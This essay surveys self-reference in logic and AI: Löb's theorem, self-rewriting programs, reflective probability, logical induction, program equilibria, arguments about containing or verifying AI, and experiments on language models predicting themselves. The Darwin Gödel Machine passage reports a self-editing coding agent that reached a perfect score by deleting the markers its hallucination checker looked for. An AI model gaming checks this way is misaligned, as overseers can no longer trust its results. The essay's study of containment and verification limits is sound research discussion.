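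An agent that reasons in T can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, if T proves that system reliable. But that successor must then give its own successor an even weaker system. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ extends T₁ in the same way. An agent that starts with T₂ can approve a T₁ successor, which can approve a T₀ successor, and the chain ends there. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, is a problem for self-improvement because an agent that can't trust even an equally powerful successor can't trust a more powerful one.

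Demski and Garrabrant call the missing ability Vingean reflection, which means trusting that a future self will pursue one's goals intelligently even though one can't predict exactly what it will do. People do this when they plan a driving route through a new city without planning each step.

Simply adding trust as an assumption causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, each agent in an endless line gets one chance to press a button, and all of them succeed if anyone ever presses it. Each agent follows the rule "press unless I can prove that a later agent will". An agent that trusts its successor's proofs can reason that the successor will either press or have a proof that someone after it will. It concludes that a later agent will press either way, so it doesn't press. Every agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses. Their belief that someone will press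 is false, but no observation ever refutes it because there are always more agents to come.

The paradox requires an endless future and a goal that doesn't penalize delay. A last agent would have no successor to rely on, so it would press the button. I would therefore not expect this exact failure in a real machine. But the paradox does show that a consistent proof system can still lead an agent to act badly, so avoiding contradiction is not enough to solve the Löbian obstacle.

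### Self-rewriting programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, environment, goal and code. It rewrites itself only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Such a rewrite is the best available according to the machine's axioms, because the comparison includes the alternatives it might find later.

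Because of incompleteness, the machine must skip any useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful from its axioms. Löb's theorem makes this worse for rewrites that install a new proof searcher, since the machine cannot prove in general that whatever the new searcher proves from the same axioms is true. In practice, the ordinary difficulty of proving that a change to a complex program will help is probably a much larger obstacle than either theorem.

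*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The program is a coding agent that runs on a fixed language model and edits its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work. Each new version attempts programming tasks, and working versions go into an archive from which later versions branch. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% for the first version to 50% for the best one after 80 rounds. Testing can find improvements that nobody could prove, but it favours whatever the test measures. In an experiment meant to stop the agent inventing the results of tools it had not used, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker looked for.

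Proof is more practical when the requirement is narrower than "this change is useful". *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a scheme in which a person or a language model proposes a change to a running program along with a proof, and a small trusted checker allows the change only if the proof is valid. In the main example, the program is an interpreter, and the proof must show that the change only adds to what the interpreter could do before. The checker accepts a change that treats a number in the position of a function as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The program can also change the rule for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up approves. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here because no level has to prove that its own checker is reliable, but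 people therefore have to take the checker's reliability on trust.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

The liar paradox has a version for probabilities, so an agent may not escape it by settling for near certainty in its own reasoning. Suppose a theory assigns probability 1 to everything it proves. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that the theory is contradictory if it also holds that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it has probability 1 does too. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then "λ has probability 1" would too. That statement is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. So λ does not have probability 1. But this is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ and must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction.

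Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small error. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result: although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own probability function P. They require P to be coherent, which means that its values come from a single weighting of all the ways the sentences could be true or false together. Their reflection principle holds for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

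If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P is certain of its own values to within any margin of error, but not necessarily of the exact values. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* applies this to a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were above 1/2, P would be certain of that and so certain that G is false, which would make P(G) zero. If P(G) were below 1/2, P would be certain that G is true, which would make P(G) one. So P(G) is exactly 1/2. P is certain that this value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2.

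Christiano and colleagues prove that such a P exists by starting with any candidate assignment and considering all the coherent assignments that would describe the candidate correctly, to within any margin. This maps each assignment to a set of assignments. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps of this kind, shows that some assignment belongs to its own set and therefore describes itself. Without the margin of error, no fixed point exists.

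The theorem shows that P exists but not how to compute it, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. According to the walkthrough, a contradiction also follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflection principle. So P describes itself accurately but cannot give probability 1 to the claim that it does, which leaves part of the original problem of self-trust unsolved. Agents that reason with P or use reflective oracles can also fall into the procrastination paradox.

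Computability is a problem for coherent probabilities in general. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider assignments that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. If the assignment only has to respect what the axioms prove, a formula can define it, but no program can compute it.

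### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that any computer could run in principle, by requiring probabilities to be coherent only in the limit. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A theorem prover slowly announces new theorems, and the prices change from day to day. The prices form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

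Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this one condition. For example, if no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, because a trader could profit without limit from any lasting error.

The condition also determines how a logical inductor prices a sentence about its own price. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price were 40 cents, χₙ would be true, and a trader who bought a share would make 60 cents. If the price were 60 cents, χₙ would be false, and a trader who sold a share would keep the 60 cents. A trader could repeat one of these trades forever if the price kept straying from 50 cents by at least some fixed amount, so the price must converge to 50 cents. Traders can't exploit the switch from true to false at 50 cents, because the definition requires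 their orders to vary continuously with the price. This continuity lets the algorithm use a fixed-point theorem to find suitable prices each day.

Logical inductors learn to trust their later beliefs more than their current ones. Roughly, if a logical inductor's current probability for a sentence is conditioned on its later probability being above 70%, the result is at least about 70%. This holds even when the inductor hasn't yet worked out the reasoning that will lead to the later probability. This is a form of Vingean reflection applied to beliefs.

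The guarantees hold only in the limit, or after a delay for which the known bounds are poor, so the probability assigned to any particular sentence today may be badly wrong. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", which seems fair.

### Tiling without proofs

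Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to agents that might modify themselves, but its agents maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They follow updateless decision theory, so they respond to each observation in the way they would have wanted to commit to before seeing it.

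If outcomes depend only on an agent's behaviour, an agent that chooses all its responses at once has no reason to modify itself, because it could have chosen the modified behaviour directly. This result is nearly trivial, since the agent never has to trust a later decision. Demski and colleagues therefore also prove a version for an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only the rule behind its other choices.

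The second result needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent's separate choices must not work against each other. The agent must also value "whatever I will judge best" at least as highly as the option that is actually best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this assumption almost violates the requirement to trust without predicting. An undated note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the assumption with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. But the agent has to explore to guarantee the best outcome, and exploring could bring back the security guard's problem.

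### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. This is called a program equilibrium. The cooperation is fragile, because one extra space in either program makes both defect.

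*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This argument can be carried out within the proof system, so the system proves □P → P and, by Löb's theorem, P itself. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

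The same reasoning made the agent take the $5. In both cases, a sentence is provable because the programs would make it true if they found a proof. The result is good here because the programs make the sentence true by cooperating.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only truths. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that defects against such a program and still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

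No real program could finish FairBot's search, because it covers infinitely many possible proofs. However, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that programs also cooperate with each other if they stop searching after a large enough number of steps.

Programs can also cooperate by running each other, if they avoid an infinite loop. A program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extended this method to games with more players. It proved that the programs need a shared source of random numbers to reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

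## What do the theorems prove about real AI systems and about minds?

The halting problem also appears in arguments about whether anyone can ensure that an AI system is safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can check in general whether a machine much more intelligent than people would harm them.

### The harm-checking theorem

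Suppose a program called Harm could decide, for any program and any input, whether running that program on that input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker could instead approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one, provided that its axioms and its definition of harm were right. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that a practical checker must have an error rate above zero, but every error can be the rejection of a harmless program. Their definition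 of containment excludes such a checker, because it requires the control method to stop a machine when it would do harm and let it run in every other case. Even the program in their proof can easily be made safe by blocking the harmful action whether or not T halts.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that engineers need proofs about particular programs, not a method that works for every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

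Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, so proving it safe would require a method that works for all programs. CSER answers that engineers could design a system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The assumption is also too weak, because the argument requires a system that not only runs arbitrary programs but also gives them the power to do harm. A web browser runs whatever scripts websites send it, but its designers can stop all of them from reading the user's files without predicting what each script will do. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under the restrictions that formal verification requires. They may be right, but that is an engineering judgement, and the theorem does not support it.

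Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the machines that print the most symbols before halting among all machines with a given number of states. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled whether each five-state machine halts, using a computer-checked proof. The proof confirmed that the best known candidate, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. No single method can do this for every number of states, but the collaborators used different methods for different classes of machine and wrote separate proofs for the few that remained.

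### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made several broader claims about the limits of control over advanced AI, and they rest on different grounds.

- **Unpredictability** is the claim that people cannot consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. Yampolskiy's main argument is that anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. This isn't a diagonal argument. It also overlooks that someone can predict a program by running a copy of it.
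- **Unexplainability** is the claim that for some decisions no explanation is both fully accurate and understandable to people. This is an argument about size: a complete account of a very large system is too long to follow, and a shorter one leaves something out.
- **Unverifiability** is the claim that nobody can verify a proof, a program or an intelligent agent with complete certainty. Yampolskiy does rely on undecidability here, but also on a regress that has nothing to do with diagonal arguments, since whatever checks the system needs checking too.

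### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always behaves as intended. They propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a judge program could check each of a model's outputs and replace any it rejects with a default it accepts. This works for any model that is sure to halt, which includes ordinary neural networks because they perform a fixed number of operations. An agent that calls a network in a loop might run forever, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

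They go too far in suggesting that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. Consider a program that, given a number n, runs some other program p for n steps and outputs "harm" if p has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it outputs "harm" for some n if and only if p halts. The inputs must therefore be limited in size as well. If they have L bits, someone could check all 2ᴸ of them in principle, but not in practice for any realistic L. The judge program avoids this problem because it examines only the outputs that occur, but somebody has to write a judge that recognises every harmful output.

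Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting the question to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. Exhaustive search can check one fixed machine, though in the worst case this takes far too long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no program can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. The theorem rules out a checker that handles every statement and every configuration. Melo and colleagues do not need such a checker, because they choose the system and prove one statement about it.

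Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and Φ turns it into another unsafe program.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- What the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes, not on how its code is written.

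By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every starting program, whether Φ leaves that program's safety status unchanged. This assumes that Φ's effect on a program depends only on the function the program computes. The assumption is unrealistic for a system that edits its own code, because two programs that compute the same function but are written differently may lead to different edits.

A more serious problem is Gumbau Mezquita's corollary that no program can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even when the current version certainly is, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. Gumbau Mezquita's own example refutes the first claim. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ always produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never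 safe, so a checker that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current version is safe, which the corollary takes as given.

The second part is also wrong. A program could learn the answer to a new question every day but take its answers only from an approved list. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet a short proof would show that it never gives an answer outside the list. The checker that Amin describes, which accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof, relies on the same idea.

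Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, is more careful and concedes that the known limits are worst-case results that leave the question open for restricted systems. Agarwal (2026) shows, for example, that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, the same problem is undecidable. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of tests cannot generally certify behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. A system can pass every test and still fail on the next input, so this result needs no diagonal argument. The limit on testing probably matters more in practice than the undecidability results, since developers rely much more on tests than on proofs.

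### Finite memory and limited time

Every real computer has finite memory, which makes its halting problem decidable. A computer with b bits of memory and no further input has 2ᵇ possible states. If it hasn't halted after 2ᵇ steps, it has repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore run the program and count the steps. This takes only about twice the memory, but the time is prohibitive because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

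Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns developed a time-limited version of the diagonal argument in 1965, as *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) recounts. If a predictor always answers within t steps, the contrary program can defeat it in only slightly more than t steps.

For a given time limit, there are problems that no predictor can solve in time. According to *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* (2016), if predictors have t(n) steps for an input of length n, and T(n) grows faster than t(n) log t(n), then some yes-or-no problem is solvable within T(n) steps but not within t(n). For example, some problem is solvable in n³ steps but not in n². Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies the same argument to decisions. Any general method of predicting decisions that take up to T steps must sometimes take more than T steps itself. Lloyd suggests that people feel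 free because they often cannot know their decisions before they make them.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a machine with a limit of T steps can never establish that it will itself halt within T steps. The proof assumes that the only way to find out what a program does is to run it step by step. But a program that answers "yes" to every question and then halts is correct when asked whether it will itself halt within T steps. As Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven would suggest, the limit applies to a predictor that has to handle every program, not to everything a program can establish about itself.

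### Halting for most programs

Hard cases may also be rare. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first published in 2006) showed that, for one standard kind of Turing machine, a fast method decides halting for almost all programs. The share of n-state programs it handles approaches 100% as n grows.

The reason is not very encouraging. The machine's tape has a left end. When there are many states, a random program nearly always enters a new state at each early step, and its instruction there is equally likely to move the machine left or right. The machine therefore wanders at random until it falls off the left end, usually before repeating a state. Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting, and their method detects it by running the program for at most n steps.

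The proof doesn't work for another common model, in which the tape is endless in both directions. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov found an easy way to decide halting only for the roughly 13.5% of programs that contain no instruction to halt. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, reported that it was still unknown whether any method could decide halting for almost all programs in that model. They prefer to study languages into which any other language's programs can be translated with at most a fixed increase in length. In these languages, the share of programs up to a given length that halt doesn't approach a limit as that length increases.

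Results about almost all programs depend on the rules for what counts as a program. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if C++ files with syntax errors counted as programs that do nothing, almost every program would be trivial. We can therefore infer little from such results about the programs people write, which are not a random sample.

### Language models that predict themselves

We need experiments to find out how well current language models predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour and nine base models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back, then asked the model to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean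 that the predictions track the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't track them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
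| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to reflect how AI assistants generally behave, but little about how the models differ from one another. The answers are also biased in the models' favour, putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic AI agent. The frontier models in the experiment, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at reporting on themselves than the smaller ones.

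None of these tasks contains a self-defeating loop, in which a model sees a prediction of its behaviour and can then do the opposite. Blandfort and Pawar also assume that asking a model about its behaviour doesn't change that behaviour. The poor results therefore come from ordinary ignorance, not from the diagonal argument.

Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour creates a loop, because the training also changes the behaviour. But nothing in this loop reverses the prediction, so it can have a fixed point. Gemma 4 31B nearly reached a fixed point after a single round, as its behaviour barely shifted. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour shifted most, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

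Other experiments gave models an easier task. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which word they would produce at a given position among the first ten of an answer, without writing it out. The models were right 38% to 60% of the time. Across this and three other tasks, they predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. One explanation is that the computation that will produce an answer already contains information about its next few words, whereas a general tendency doesn't show up in any single computation. Blandfort and Pawar found some support for this. Training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts from 46% to 74%, but hardly improved its predictions of its general tendencies.

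Researchers disagree about whether such successes involve special access to the model's own workings. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models predict similar models best, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang's *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers about their own behaviour, but did not consistently find that the gains came from special access. The evidence so far favours the sceptics, although *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) treats the question as open.

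### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that people differ from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

1. Suppose some machine can do all the mathematics that a certain person can. The statements it can prove make up a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence G.
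3. The person can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

Step 3 is the weak one. F itself proves "if F is consistent, then G", so the machine can prove this as well as the person can. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, as Hilary Putnam had already objected in 1960. A system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning would be enormous, and reading through it would not reveal whether it leads to a contradiction. It might well contain one. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, published axioms he thought were sound, and Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

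Penrose replied that people can correct their mistakes and know that their considered mathematical reasoning is sound. Someone who knew this and supposed that they were F could conclude that F is consistent and therefore that G is true. This is a contradiction, because F cannot prove G. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know we are sound. Any reasoner who is certain of being sound reaches a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine, for reasons much like those behind Löb's theorem.

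A person can also be unable to assert a true sentence consistently. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that does not make them better mathematicians than Lucas.

The theorems support a weaker conclusion than that the mind surpasses every machine. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine but be unable to establish which one. Gödel concluded in 1951 only that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for people. He believed the first but did not claim to have proved it.

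### Hofstadter's strange loops

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Gödel's sentence refers to itself even though the rules of arithmetic concern only numbers, and Hofstadter thinks a self arises in much the same way. Neurons follow physical laws and understand nothing, but patterns in their activity represent the world and, eventually, the person they belong to. That representation affects what the person does, which in turn changes the representation. Hofstadter calls this a strange loop and identifies it with the "I". On this view, self-reference creates a self, and a machine could have one too.

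Hofstadter's account of the self is a model of the mind, not a theorem. Gödel proved that a formal system can contain sentences about itself, but not that a system with such sentences has a self. A quine describes itself perfectly, yet few people would say it has a self. A defender of Hofstadter can answer that a quine's self-description is too simple and does not guide its behaviour in a changing world. But that answer explains the self mostly through psychology and uses Gödel's theorem as an analogy.

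*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) reports an experiment inspired by Hofstadter's idea. Ten language models described themselves, and the researchers gave each description to other models as instructions, then compared the models' choices on 110 questions about preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two runs of the same model scored 0.98 and unrelated models scored about 0.89. On average, giving other models a model's self-description did not bring their choices closer to its own, but giving them a list of its actual answers raised the score to about 0.96.

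The other models could follow a description when it contained the right information. When Babu and colleagues gave a model an explicit set of preferences, its self-description passed them on almost as well as the original instructions did. Babu and colleagues do not claim to have tested Hofstadter's thesis. A quine succeeds where these models failed because it contains all the text it needs to reproduce itself, while a language model cannot read its own weights when it describes itself.
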